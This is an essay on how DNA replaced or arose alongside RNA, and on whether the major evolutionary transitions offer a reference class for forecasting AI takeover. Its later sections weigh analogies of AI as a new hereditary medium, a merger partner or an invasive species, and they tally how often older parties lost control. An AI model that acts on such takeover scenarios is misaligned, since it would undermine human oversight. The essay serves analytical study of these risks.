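Most biologists accept that RNA carried heredity before DNA did, but they disagree about how DNA took over. Some chemists think there may have been no replacement, because the building blocks of both molecules could have formed together before life began.

### Why biologists think RNA came first

RNA still does some of the most basic work in every cell. Cells build proteins in the ribosome, a large structure of RNA and protein whose RNA decodes the gene's message and joins the amino acids together. RNase P, which trims the small RNAs that carry amino acids to the ribosome, is also an RNA enzyme. Proteins are usually much better than RNA at speeding up reactions, so it would be odd for RNA to do this work if proteins had been available from the start. Poole, Horinouchi and colleagues (2014), in *The Case for an Early Biological Origin of DNA*,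 call the ribosome compelling evidence for an RNA world.

The evidence that DNA came after RNA is in how cells make DNA. The two molecules differ only in their sugar, which has one oxygen atom fewer in DNA, and in one base, which is thymine in DNA and uracil in RNA. Cells first make a unit of RNA, and then an enzyme called ribonucleotide reductase removes the oxygen. Every known organism relies on this enzyme, apart from a few bacteria that take DNA units from their hosts. Because cells make DNA's units by modifying RNA's, biologists infer that cells could probably make RNA before they could make DNA.

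The enzyme works by producing free radicals, which are so reactive that they would break down an enzyme made of RNA. Cells therefore probably needed protein enzymes before they could make DNA this way. This is the main support for the usual view that RNA came first, then protein, then DNA.

But the way cells make DNA now may not be the way they first made it. Poole and colleagues describe a simpler reaction that builds deoxyribose from two small molecules without free radicals. Cells in all three of life's main groups have the enzyme for it, but they use it in reverse, to break down old DNA units. Biochemists have run the reaction forwards in a test tube but never in a living cell, which contains too little of one ingredient. RNA enzymes could plausibly have carried out every step, so DNA might have appeared before proteins. If early cells did use this route, ribonucleotide reductase has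 since replaced it everywhere. The surviving enzymes are equally compatible with cells having only ever used them to break down DNA.

Furukawa, Sunami and colleagues, in *Bio-essential sugars in samples from asteroid Bennu* (2025), reported ribose in material a spacecraft brought back from the asteroid. According to NASA, they did not find deoxyribose, and researchers think this supports the RNA world hypothesis. The support is slight, because deoxyribose can also form in space without life. Nuevo, Cooper and Sandford showed this in *Deoxyribose and deoxysugar derivatives from photoprocessed astrophysical ice analogues* (2018), where they made it by shining ultraviolet light on frozen water and methanol. The Bennu samples suggest that ribose was more common than deoxyribose in the early solar system, but they are poor evidence about which molecules the first organisms used.

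### Gradual replacement inside cells

In the standard account, which *Microbes as Key Players During Evolution* (2026) follows, selection favoured DNA as a store of information after proteins had taken over most of RNA's chemical work. According to Poole and colleagues, cells first made DNA that still contained uracil and later replaced the uracil with thymine. This replacement may have helped cells repair their DNA, because cytosine, another base, sometimes decays into uracil. A cell can recognise this as damage only if its DNA does not normally contain uracil.

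It is hard to explain why the first cells with DNA did better than their neighbours. DNA's stability allows longer genomes, but a cell that has just acquired DNA doesn't have one yet, and natural selection cannot favour a change for benefits that arrive many generations later. The advantage in repair has the same problem, because it depends on repair enzymes that would also have had to evolve.

Takeuchi, Hogeweg and Koonin (2011), in *On the Origin of DNA Genomes*, used a computer model to look for an immediate benefit of DNA. Their simulated RNA molecules could copy others and be copied themselves, but not at the same time. This favours parasites, which never copy anything and so are always available to be copied. If a working molecule spent half its time copying others, for example, a parasite would be available for copying twice as long. The modellers then let mutations produce "DNA",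 which they defined as a molecule that could be copied but could not copy others. DNA spread, and once it held the information, RNA molecules no longer had to spend time as templates and the system resisted parasites better. Reproduction was slower, though, because each cycle needed four kinds of molecule instead of one.

The model shows that a separate store of information can be immediately useful, but not why that store should be DNA. DNA can speed up reactions in the laboratory, although the model treats it as inert. Boza, Szilágyi and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of the Division of Labor between Genes and Enzymes*, also found in simulations that some RNA molecules could serve mainly as genes and others as enzymes, so a cell could have gained much of the benefit without any new material.

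### Viruses as the first users of DNA

Patrick Forterre thinks that viruses had DNA before cells did. *International Summer School, 'From Genome to Life'* (2002), a conference report, records his argument that stability and accurate copying cannot explain how the first DNA organism arose. He proposed that DNA began as a viral defence.

*Viruses and cells intertwined since the dawn of evolution* sets out the steps. Viruses with RNA genomes infected cells that also had RNA genomes, and the cells protected themselves with enzymes that cut up foreign RNA. A virus then acquired ribonucleotide reductase and converted its genome into a form of DNA, which those enzymes could not cut. Another enzyme later replaced the uracil in this DNA with thymine. Eventually cells captured the viral enzymes and converted their own genomes to DNA. Poole and colleagues point out that this would have cancelled the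 viruses' advantage.

This account explains how DNA could have been useful immediately, since a virus that escapes destruction benefits at once. It also fits the fact that many modern viruses carry their own versions of the enzymes that make DNA's building blocks, and that some viruses of bacteria still have uracil in their DNA. Poole and colleagues think Forterre's account explains better than any other why life has so many unrelated enzymes for making and copying DNA.

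However, viruses and their hosts exchange genes in both directions, so a virus that has these enzymes today may have taken them from a cell. Forterre's account also requires cells with RNA genomes to have been complex enough to have defences, and Takeuchi and colleagues doubt that such cells were realistic. The number of transfers is also unsettled. *The ancient Virus World and evolution of cells* describes a version in which the ancestors of bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes each got DNA from a different virus. In a comment published with *The Last Universal Common Ancestor*, Forterre wrote that he was inclined to return to a simpler version with only two transfers.

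### RNA and DNA together from the start

Both accounts assume that RNA existed for a long time without DNA. In *Selective prebiotic formation of RNA pyrimidine and DNA purine nucleosides*, Xu, Chmela and colleagues (2020) tested whether chemistry could have supplied both before cells existed. They worked with nucleosides, building blocks made of a sugar and a base but without the phosphate that links them into a chain. Using ingredients that could have existed on the early Earth, they heated a dry mixture to 150°C, exposed it to ultraviolet light and treated it with nitrous acid. The final mixture contained two RNA nucleosides and two DNA nucleosides. In one version of the experiment, 84 per cent of the RNA nucleosides survived the three steps that produced the DNA ones.

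Xu, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Prebiotic Photochemical Coproduction of Purine Ribo- and Deoxyribonucleosides*, then made RNA and DNA versions of the same bases side by side. In alkaline water under ultraviolet light, the yield was about 15 per cent for RNA and 43 per cent for DNA. Together, the two experiments provide only two of the four DNA letters. They provide all four RNA letters if inosine can stand in for guanosine, which nobody has yet made convincingly.

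The chemists suggest that the first genetic molecules were mixtures of RNA and DNA units. Selection would then have favoured purer chains, and RNA and DNA would have specialised in different work. On this account, DNA never displaced an established predecessor.

Like the Miller–Urey experiment, this work shows only what could have happened. Other reviewers are cautious about how closely any laboratory recipe matches what happened on the early Earth. *Complex and Messy Prebiotic Chemistry* (2026) notes that many reactions yield non-standard and modified bases along with the standard ones. *Approaching life in a test tube with prebiotic chemistry* (2026) reports that chemists still have no efficient way to attach a finished base to a sugar, so they have to build nucleosides in stages instead.

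A joint origin also weakens one argument for RNA first, which is that cells today make DNA units from RNA units. Early cells could have collected both kinds of unit from their surroundings until the supply ran out. They would then have had to make their own, and converting RNA units into DNA units would have been efficient. If an RNA-first history made this arrangement certain and a joint origin gave it a 50% chance, the likelihood ratio in favour of RNA first would be only 2. The RNA in the ribosome shows that RNA enzymes preceded protein ones, but not whether DNA was also present.

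### Whether DNA copying arose once or twice

Biologists have tried to date the switch to DNA by comparing the machinery that living cells use to copy it. Some of the central parts are unrelated in different groups of organisms, although biologists had expected the machinery to be much the same everywhere, as the machinery for making proteins is.

| Part | Bacteria | Archaea | Eukaryotes |
|---|---|---|---|
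| Main enzyme that copies DNA | PolC | PolD in most, PolB in some | PolB |
| Primase, which starts each new strand | Unrelated to the other two | Related to the eukaryotic one | Related to the archaeal one |
| Sliding clamp, which holds the copying enzyme in place | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Enzyme that copies DNA into RNA | Shared | Shared | Shared |

In 1999 Leipe, Aravind and Koonin proposed that DNA copying had evolved twice, once in the line leading to bacteria and once in the line leading to archaea and eukaryotes. According to *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, they thought the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, had a mixed system, in which an enzyme copied information from RNA into DNA.

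Poole and colleagues show that the same facts fit another history. LUCA could have had a full set of DNA-copying enzymes, and one lineage could later have replaced some of them with unrelated ones that did the same job. This kind of replacement happened in mitochondria. Their ancestor had the standard enzyme for copying DNA into RNA, but most mitochondria now use a different one that probably came from a virus. Biologists can tell because one small group of eukaryotes, the jakobids, still has the original. Because such replacements are common, finding unrelated enzymes in two lineages does little to show that each evolved DNA copying separately.

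Koonin himself changed his mind in *The replication machinery of LUCA* (Koonin, Krupovic and colleagues, 2020), which bases a new account on the recently solved structure of PolD. PolD's catalytic core is related to the core of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA in every cell. Koonin and his colleagues propose that both descend from one enzyme that copied RNA into RNA before DNA existed. On this view, LUCA copied its DNA with an early form of PolD, and most archaea still use PolD. Bacteria replaced it with PolC, while early eukaryotes replaced its core with PolB, which probably came from a virus, but kept one end of the old protein, which is still recognisable.

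Koonin and colleagues judge an RNA-based LUCA unlikely because all three groups share the clamp and several other parts, and LUCA seems to have been complex. The clamp is reasonable evidence, although its original function is unclear and it may have had another use before cells had DNA. Their account is not evidence that RNA came first, because they assume an earlier stage with RNA genomes and proteins.

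Later papers disagree. *Chemical Evolution of Life on Earth* (2025) also suggests that PolD may have been the first enzyme to copy DNA genomes. By contrast, *Natural History of DNA-Dependent DNA Polymerases* (2023) argues that DNA originated at least twice among bacteria and once among archaea, and that viruses spread the machinery. *The Possible Crystallization Process in the Origin of Bacteria, Archaea, Viruses* (2024) proposes that two sets of copying machinery evolved independently. *The selfish ribosome* (2026) traces at least two unrelated enzymes for copying RNA back to the earliest stages of evolution. If RNA copying evolved more than once, it would be less surprising if DNA copying had too.

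### What genome the common ancestor had

The size of LUCA's genome is also evidence about whether it had DNA. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) compared the family trees of thousands of genes with a tree of 350 archaea and 350 bacteria to estimate the probability that LUCA had each gene. They inferred that LUCA lived about 4.2 billion years ago and had a genome of about 2.75 million letters, enough to encode some 2,600 proteins. That genome is roughly 90 times as long as the usual limit of 30,000 letters for an RNA genome. LUCA therefore either had DNA or copied RNA far more accurately than the limit allows. Poole and colleagues take the second possibility seriously because modern enzymes that make RNA can correct some of their own mistakes.

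Moody and colleagues also give LUCA a 97 per cent probability of having reverse gyrase, an enzyme that twists DNA and is typical of microbes that live in very hot places. They give it an 88 per cent probability of having an enzyme that repairs ultraviolet damage to DNA. Both enzymes act on DNA, so an organism without it would have had little use for them.

These estimates are less independent than they look. Moody and colleagues calculated LUCA's genome size from the relationship between gene families and total proteins in modern bacteria and archaea, all of which have DNA. They also describe the history of reverse gyrase as complex. A gene that arose later and spread from one lineage to another can look as though both inherited it from LUCA, although the team's method tries to allow for such transfers.

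LUCA's complexity is disputed. *Intermediate stages in the origin of metabolism at a phosphorylating hydrothermal vent* (2026) concludes that LUCA's core metabolism was incomplete and describes its ribosome as simpler than any modern one, with only 33 proteins. A simpler LUCA would have needed a smaller genome, which would weaken the argument from genome size. By contrast, *A new LUCApedia database for data-driven research on early evolutionary history* (2025) describes LUCA's metabolism as complex and says it most likely had a DNA genome.

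LUCA was more likely DNA-based than not, given the shared clamp, the large genome and the DNA-handling enzymes. If so, the switch to DNA happened more than four billion years ago. The collision that formed the Moon about 4.51 billion years ago would have sterilised the planet, so life had roughly 300 million years to begin, pass through any RNA stage and acquire DNA. Nobody knows how much of that time the switch took.

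### What clay ancestors would have left behind

Cairns-Smith's proposed clay ancestors lie even further back, and his theory gives little reason to expect any trace of them. The new material would have taken over clay's functions without copying its pattern of flaws, so no modern gene would preserve that pattern. A crystal in an ancient rock wouldn't help much either, unless geologists could tell its inherited flaws from accidental ones.

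A more promising test would be to break up a growing crystal in the laboratory and check whether the pieces reproduced its flaws, and whether some flaws helped crystals to grow or spread. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry found no convincing evidence of such heredity. Clay appears in current research as a possible aid to RNA's formation rather than as its ancestor. *A new LUCApedia database* lists clay with hot vents and ice as a possible setting for the origin of life, and *Making Molecules with Clay* (2019) discusses clay-like minerals in connection with the chemistry of nucleic acids.

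The theory's supporters are open about how little they know. *Enumerating genetic takeovers*, an essay on The Origin of Life, a website sympathetic to Cairns-Smith, expresses some confidence that at least one takeover happened, but leaves open how many there were and when the last one took place. Another essay on the site imagines a sceptic who asks why anyone should believe in ancestors whose only role was to be wiped out, and answers that their successors might not have been able to form without them.

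That answer depends on how hard it is to make RNA without life, the problem that led Cairns-Smith to propose clay ancestors. The experiments on nucleosides have made the problem look less severe but have not solved it. A world with clay ancestors and a world without them would probably leave the same traces, so the lack of evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does not refute the theory. But it leaves Moravec's most dramatic precedent, the complete disappearance of an older hereditary material, without any direct support.

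### Whether the change was a takeover

If RNA-based cells produced the first DNA and then came to rely on it, the change was a genetic takeover in Cairns-Smith's sense, but a mild one. DNA is so similar to RNA that an enzyme can copy a sequence directly from one to the other, so genes could have survived the switch letter for letter. Some writers who accept other genetic takeovers therefore call this one a storage upgrade.

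RNA also kept most of its other functions. Cells even use it to copy DNA, starting each new strand with a short piece of RNA that they later remove. RNA is still the hereditary material of many viruses, including poliovirus.

The switch to DNA has different implications for AI depending on which history is right. If DNA gradually replaced RNA inside cells, then a system can lose a central role to something it produced, as Moravec's argument requires. Even then, RNA remained indispensable, so the precedent would fit a future in which AI ran the world's records and plans but still needed people.

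Takeuchi and colleagues' model supports the idea that DNA was useful because it did less than RNA, which allowed a division of labour. DNA is still a passive molecule that other molecules read, copy and repair, and it is hard to say whether DNA or those other molecules are in control. People who compare AI to DNA because both store information might equally compare AI to proteins, which carry out most of a cell's functions.

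In Forterre's account, DNA began as a weapon of parasitic viruses, which makes this account seem the most alarming at first, but cells acquired DNA and benefited from it, while the viruses lost their advantage. The same history could support either a warning about hostile software or an argument that societies will learn to use it. If RNA and DNA instead formed together, DNA had no established system to displace, so its origin is not a precedent for replacement.

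### Why the complex cell is better known

Biologists know much more about eukaryogenesis than about the origin of DNA. Both partners in eukaryogenesis have living relatives, and the mitochondrion still carries some of its own genes. No known cell, however, has an RNA genome. RNA viruses may descend from very early forms of life, but they reproduce inside modern cells, so biologists cannot learn from them how an RNA-based cell would have worked.

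Age is part of the reason, since the switch to DNA probably happened about two billion years before the mitochondrion arrived, and information about ancestors is lost over time. The position of the two events on the tree of life matters more. Bacteria and archaea separated long before eukaryogenesis, so biologists can compare eukaryotes with lineages that never went through it. If LUCA already had DNA, every known cell descends from an organism that had completed the switch, leaving no unaffected lineage for comparison. Kay and colleagues could use fossils and duplicated genes to estimate when the host's parts evolved, whereas the origin of DNA can only be dated to the broad window between the formation of the Moon and LUCA.

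Researchers have one advantage with DNA because they can test individual chemical steps in a laboratory. Poole and colleagues suggest going further by testing whether the simpler route to DNA's building blocks could replace the usual one in a living cell.

Hardly anyone doubts that two organisms merged to form the complex cell, though biologists still argue about when the bacterium arrived and what the host was like. It is less certain that DNA replaced RNA at all, although it probably did. Nobody has found a living cell with an RNA genome or a lineage that branched off before the switch, either of which would give biologists the kind of comparison that the Asgard archaea have provided for eukaryotes.

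## Whether the events form one class, and whether there are more of them

To calculate how often takeovers happen, a forecaster has to divide the number of takeovers by the number of cases. That requires deciding which cases to count and what outcome to record for each, even if the forecaster knows the full history of DNA and the complex cell.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecast takes its frequency. Most things belong to many such classes, and different classes can lead to contradictory forecasts. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten English people but helped nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both could be true, because most English people did not have tuberculosis. An English person with tuberculosis would belong to both classes, and the two frequencies would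 support opposite decisions about whether to go.

Figures for English people with tuberculosis would help an English person with the disease decide whether to go to Madeira, but that person also has a particular age, job and medical history. Each extra detail makes the class a better match but leaves fewer people in it, until it contains only the person deciding, whose outcome is not yet known.

Philosophers had often treated the reference class problem as a flaw in frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that rival theories have the same flaw. For example, some people think of probability as a degree of belief. If they accept any consistent set of beliefs, their theory gives no guidance about what to expect. If they require beliefs to match the evidence, they have to say which class of evidence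 counts.

Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears once people stop looking for the one true probability of an event. In his view, an event has a probability only given some description of it, so the traveller has one probability as an English person and another as a patient. But the traveller still has to decide which to act on, and Hájek concedes that he has no solution to that.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across a large set of predictions, although they cannot solve it for any one of them. They would therefore not solve it for an AI takeover, which would be a single case.

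Moravec describes AI as a new medium of inheritance, Rainey and Hochberg as a partner in a merger, and Hendrycks as something like an invasive species. AI is also a tool, and people have made many tools without losing control of the future to any of them. All four descriptions have some truth in them, but each puts AI in a different reference class, and the frequency of takeover differs greatly between classes. To prefer one class, a forecaster needs a reason to think that its members share whatever causes the outcome.

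### One list with two kinds of change

The 1995 list of major transitions combines two kinds of event, new ways of storing information and new kinds of individual. The biologist David Queller joked in a review that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had written two books, "The Acquisition of Inheritance Characteristics" and "Cooperators since Life Began". Szathmáry calls the combination "a feature rather than a bug". Anything that evolves by natural selection has to multiply and pass on its traits, so he expects great changes in evolution to involve both. He thinks every entry on his revised list arguably includes some new form of inheritance.

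Biologists have good reason to study these changes together, but that doesn't give a forecaster reason to expect them to end in the same way. If DNA replaced RNA, one material took over another's function, whereas the single cells that formed bodies kept their DNA and lost their independence.

Other biologists and philosophers have criticized the list more harshly. Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson complained in 2011 about its "theoretical inconsistency." Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell argued in 2016 that both the original list and the revised one include events that fail any test meant to cover them all, and omit others that would pass.

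The biologist Matthew Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, compares eight versions of the list, from 1974 to his own. Only three events are on all eight:

- the origin of eukaryotes
- the origin of multicellular life
- the origin of colonies in which some members do not reproduce

The genetic code appears on only two of the lists. It is the closest entry to the switch from RNA to DNA, so Moravec's kind of precedent is a marginal member of the class, while Rainey and Hochberg's is a central one.

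Herron compares the problem to the status of Pluto, which astronomers stopped calling a planet in 2006. They had found many similar objects beyond Neptune, and a category is useful only if people can generalise about its members. He would count a change as a major transition only if it produced a new population of individuals that selection can act on. That excludes the genetic code and human language but includes some events that most versions omit, such as very close partnerships between species. He hopes the larger sample will make it easier to find general principles, but these would be about how individuals form. Moravec's argument is about one hereditary system replacing another, so the extra cases would not strengthen it.

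Human societies are a doubtful member of the class for another reason. McShea (2023) says in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* that when a larger individual forms around smaller ones, selection strips parts from the smaller ones. Mitochondria, for example, have lost most of their genes. McShea finds little evidence that people have lost parts in this way. He concludes that human societies either have not gone far towards becoming individuals or are undergoing some other kind of change. Rainey also says it is challenging, though not impossible, to argue that humans are the product of a transition in individuality.

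Some writers have treated the list of major transitions as a list of improbable steps toward human intelligence, which Mills and colleagues call a category error. Some versions of the list include naked mole-rat colonies, which had nothing to do with human origins. Treating it as a list of takeovers would be a similar misuse, because nobody chose the entries by asking who ended up in control.

### Other classes that could include AI

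The list of events depends on where the research starts. In *Mass Extinctions as Major Transitions*, Currie distinguishes research that starts from a theory, as most work on the transitions does, from research that starts from a pattern in the fossil record. Palaeontologists who started from the fossils might well include mass extinctions. The class would then contain far more disappearances, but many would be poor models for a takeover. For example, an asteroid killed the dinosaurs before mammals filled many of their roles, so the mammals did not have to displace them.

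AI might also belong with changes in how animals think. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, propose five major changes in the organisation of nervous systems:

| Organisation | How information moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Through local links in a diffuse net of nerves | Hydra |
| Centralised | From the senses through a brain to the body | Flatworm |
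| Recurrent | Around loops, so that results feed back into earlier steps | Insects |
| Laminated | Through several systems of loops that work in parallel | Birds and other vertebrates |
| Reflective | Through a system that can alter its own organisation | Humans |

None of the older designs disappeared when a newer one evolved. Someone who placed AI in this class could argue that new kinds of mind add to the old ones without replacing them. But the three researchers used living animals to illustrate each design, so an older design that had died out would probably be missing from the list. They also warn that people tend to call a change major because it is striking, or because it makes humans special.

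Rainey's latest class, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, may describe AI best, because it covers components that arise inside a lineage. But none of his examples is a completed union between a lineage and a different kind of component that it produced, so we can't use them to estimate how often such unions occur.

### Relatives and strangers

Even among transitions in individuality, members joined under different conditions. A skin cell leaves no descendants after the body dies, but its genes can still be passed on because the body's eggs or sperm carry the same ones. Worker bees similarly help their queen reproduce because they share genes with her offspring. Szathmáry says kinship is the main control on conflict in these fraternal transitions, which join relatives.

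Egalitarian transitions, which join different kinds of organisms, depend mainly on some fairness in reproduction, because one partner cannot produce the other. A lichen, for example, is a partnership between a fungus and an alga. The fungal cells can never give rise to algal ones, so the lichen would lose the alga if the alga stopped reproducing. Partners that reproduce fairly can still have unequal control. Mitochondria still multiply inside cells, but the host's genes largely determine when.

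A body or a beehive is therefore a poor precedent for a union of humans with AI, since neither humans nor AI could pass on the other's inheritance by reproducing alone. The relevant part of Szathmáry's list is much shorter. It includes the eukaryotic cell and plastids, and he also classes the genetic code as an egalitarian transition.

Szathmáry's account of the genetic code describes how separate lineages can become inseparable. In this account, two early lineages of cells built their proteins from partly different sets of amino acids. When the machinery for both sets ended up in one cell, amino acids from each set began to appear in all the cell's proteins, including the enzymes that handled the other set. Neither set of machinery could then work or reproduce without the other, and Szathmáry writes that there is "practically no way back". Neither lineage had to defeat the other. The account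 is a hypothesis about events before the last universal common ancestor, so it illustrates a possible mechanism rather than a well-documented case.

Szathmáry's list also favours successful transitions. He puts some events in a separate column of "limited transitions" because they have the usual features of a major transition but did not lead to a great variety of descendants. He adds that some of them may yet do so over the coming billions of years. The main list leaves out partnerships that formed but did not diversify, and a forecaster needs to count those too.

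### How the coding changes the count

Suppose a forecaster accepts the 1995 list anyway. The next step is coding, which means deciding what result to record for each case. Six of the transitions had these results for the older party:

| Transition | Older party | Does it still live independently? | Does it survive as a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate genes to chromosomes | Genes that copied themselves alone | Not outside cells, as far as anyone knows | Yes, as genes on chromosomes |
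| RNA to DNA | Cells with RNA genomes | None known | Yes, as the RNA in every cell |
| Complex cells | Archaea and bacteria | Yes | Yes, as mitochondria and much of the host's machinery |
| Multicellular bodies | Single-celled eukaryotes | Yes | Yes, as the cells of the body |
| Insect colonies | Solitary insects | Yes | Yes, as queens and workers |
| Human societies with language | Other primates | Yes | No |

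The frequency of takeovers among the six events depends on the definition. If a takeover means that the older party vanished completely, none of the events counts. If it means that the older party no longer lives independently, two count (33 per cent), and both are among the oldest and most poorly understood. If it means that the participants lost their independence or a central role, all except human societies count (83 per cent).

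The result also depends on what counts as one event. Szathmáry notes that multicellularity arose more than 20 times. If a forecaster counts 20 of these origins separately, the total rises from six events to 25. The share of events in which the older party no longer lives independently falls to 8 per cent, and the share in which the participants lost their independence or a central role rises to 96 per cent.

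The choice of the older party matters as much. Free-living archaea and bacteria still flourish, so it is hard to call the origin of eukaryotes a replacement. But the bacteria that became mitochondria did lose their independence. A forecaster would therefore record survival for bacteria in general but absorption for that lineage. Similarly, some people could merge with AI while others did not.

Human societies are a more worrying case if the older party is the Neanderthals rather than other primates. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and Mills and colleagues report that researchers still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction. The outcome is also hard to classify, because many people today carry some Neanderthal DNA. And the case is far too recent to be a deep-time precedent.

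### Whether a rerun would go the same way

A forecaster who has only one case of a transition would like to know whether it could easily have turned out differently. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould raised this question in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, about animal fossils roughly 508 million years old. He imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape, erasing everything after a chosen point and letting it run again. *Replaying evolution* (Blount, 2017) explains that either much the same living world would evolve again or a different one would.

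Gould, by contrast, believed that evolutionary outcomes depend on earlier accidents (contingency), and he called the history of life "utterly unpredictable and quite unrepeatable". If he was right, the outcome of one ancient merger would be a poor guide even to a second merger between similar microbes.

Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, replied by pointing to convergence, the separate evolution of similar features. In *Evolution* (2010), whose subtitle describes evolution as predictable "like any other science", he notes that bacteria and archaea separately evolved rotating motors that drive the tails they swim with. Members of both groups also adapted independently to extremely salty water and to water above its normal boiling point. He takes such repetition as a sign that only a limited number of solutions work, so evolution tends to find them again.

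Conway Morris's examples are mostly features of organisms, such as a way of swimming or of surviving heat. An argument about AI takeover needs examples of a recurring relationship in which one party ends up controlling another. Many lineages can evolve an eye because light behaves the same way everywhere, but it is less clear that control depends on anything so constant.

Convergence also becomes less likely the more the starting points differ. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* (2026) explains that selection can work only with what a lineage has inherited, and that chance pushes separate lineages further apart. Two related fish in similar lakes may therefore evolve the same solution when two distant lineages would not. Convergence among cells only weakly supports a prediction about AI, which has no cellular ancestors.

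### Twelve reruns in a laboratory

Biologists can rerun evolution on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain. Researchers move the bacteria into fresh, sugary broth every day and take samples every 500 generations, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*. They freeze the samples, which lets them restart a population from an earlier point.

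The broth contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and plenty of citrate, which E. coli normally cannot use when oxygen is present. A cell that could eat citrate would have a large supply of food to itself. According to the original paper's summary, reproduced in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*, no population evolved this ability for more than 30,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. One population had evolved it by generation 31,500 and then grew larger and more diverse.

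To test whether the delay was due to a single, extremely rare mutation, the researchers restarted evolution from frozen samples. They found no citrate users among more than eight trillion cells of the original ancestor, but bacteria from later in the successful population's history evolved the ability significantly more often. Some earlier change had made the later one possible, which is the kind of contingency Gould described.

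Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, reported that only one of the 12 populations had evolved the ability to use citrate after 30 years. They think a population had to stay capable of evolving citrate use until competition eased, because better glucose eaters could otherwise crowd out a weak citrate eater before it improved.

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) doubt that the result shows much about contingency. They acknowledge that no more citrate users have appeared in Lenski's populations in about 20 years, but think this is misleading. Their own group had selected directly for the ability and got it within about 100 generations. Both results can be right, because a change may be easy under some conditions and rare under others. An estimate of how often a change occurs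 is therefore useful only under similar conditions, which is the reference class problem again.

The experiment has a clear advantage over any ancient transition for estimating frequencies, because the researchers know that 11 of the 12 attempts have not succeeded. With the eukaryotic cell, biologists can observe only the successful lineage, so they cannot tell whether its success was typical.

Lenski's experiment also shows that the recorded outcome can depend on when someone checks. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, describe how the older type of bacteria in the successful population went on eating glucose, along with substances that the citrate eaters released. The two types lived side by side for more than 10,000 generations before the older type died out. A biologist would have recorded the older type as surviving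 independently during the coexistence and as extinct afterward.

### Why ancient innovations look unique

If eukaryotes or DNA arose only once, biologists cannot compare separate origins. But an event that looks unique may have happened several times. To examine this possibility, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij reviewed 23 innovations that biologists considered unique and 55 that had evolved repeatedly, UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* reports of his 2006 work. The supposedly unique innovations included the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, and the repeated ones included eyes, ears and venom injection. According to Live Science, most of the supposedly unique innovations were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones were much younger.

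There is no obvious reason why innovations should have evolved repeatedly less often in the distant past, given the same planet and plenty of time. Vermeij proposed that other instances of the old innovations had been lost. He noted that new features often belong to very small groups. For example, several lineages of marine snails separately evolved a tooth on the edge of the shell, which they use to attack prey. Mills and colleagues report that, among the groups in Vermeij's study that had independently evolved a repeated innovation and had a fossil record, between 50 and 75 per cent contained five species or fewer. A group that small can easily die out and leave no evidence that it existed.

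He also suggested that two origins could look like one even when both lineages survive. If the lineages were closely related, or the innovations arose at nearly the same time, later genetic changes could accumulate until the two histories were indistinguishable.

The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler argued in 1986 that a feature requiring many genes was unlikely to disappear without leaving some trace in later generations. On that view, a complicated feature that looks unique probably is. But the argument covers only lineages that lose the feature and survive. If a whole lineage with the feature went extinct, there would be no later generations to carry a trace of it.

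Mills and colleagues apply Vermeij's reasoning to eukaryotes. Palaeontologists have found many fossils from between 2.5 billion and 540 million years ago that look roughly eukaryotic but are hard to classify. Some might belong to extinct lineages that began with separate mergers of archaea and bacteria, though nobody has shown that any of them do.

Vermeij's argument shows only that other origins could have vanished. Biologists would expect to find a single surviving lineage if complex cells had evolved only once, but also if they had evolved several times and all but one lineage had died out, so finding one is weak evidence about how easily complex cells evolve. Any lost mergers might also have ended differently, with the guest in control or with both partners dead.

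Another explanation is that the first lineage to succeed prevented later ones from getting started. Darwin had a similar idea about the origin of life. He thought existing organisms would quickly eat any new living matter. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, tested the idea on the ability to get energy from light, which has evolved twice. One system uses chlorophyll or a similar pigment, and the other uses retinal, a simpler pigment attached to a single small protein.

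Both systems store energy by moving protons across a membrane. The chlorophyll system usually moves two to four protons for each particle of light it absorbs, while the retinal system moves only one. But the retinal system takes fewer resources to build, because the chlorophyll system is at least five times as large. In the researchers' model, chlorophyll was more efficient in dim light and retinal in bright light. The advantage switched near the light level above which retinal is unusually common in the ocean. Together, the two systems left no conditions in which a crude newcomer could compete.

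Burnetti and colleagues think retinal probably came first. Chlorophyll systems could still have become established later because, unlike retinal systems, they can also power the conversion of carbon dioxide into living material. Even an inefficient early version would therefore have been useful.

They suggest that eukaryotes may have blocked later complex cells in the same way, but their model covers only the use of light. If this is right, a single origin does not imply that the event was improbable, because it could have been easy until one lineage had done it. Any list of transitions would also leave out the failed attempts, in all of which the incumbent kept its place.

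### Mergers that happened more than once

Endosymbiosis offers better evidence than most transitions because microbes have several times moved into other cells and become organelles, which are working parts of the cell. The origin of plastids is the best-known repeat of the mitochondrial merger. In 2024 a team led by Tyler Coale and Jonathan Zehr reported a much younger case, in which a bacterium living inside the marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* had become an organelle that converts nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use.

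| Organelle | Guest | Host | When the partnership began | Where it is found today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion | Alphaproteobacterium | Probably an archaeon | Probably by about 2.2 billion years ago | Nearly all eukaryotes |
| Plastid | Cyanobacterium | Eukaryote | More than 1 billion years ago | More than 500,000 species of land plant, and many algae |
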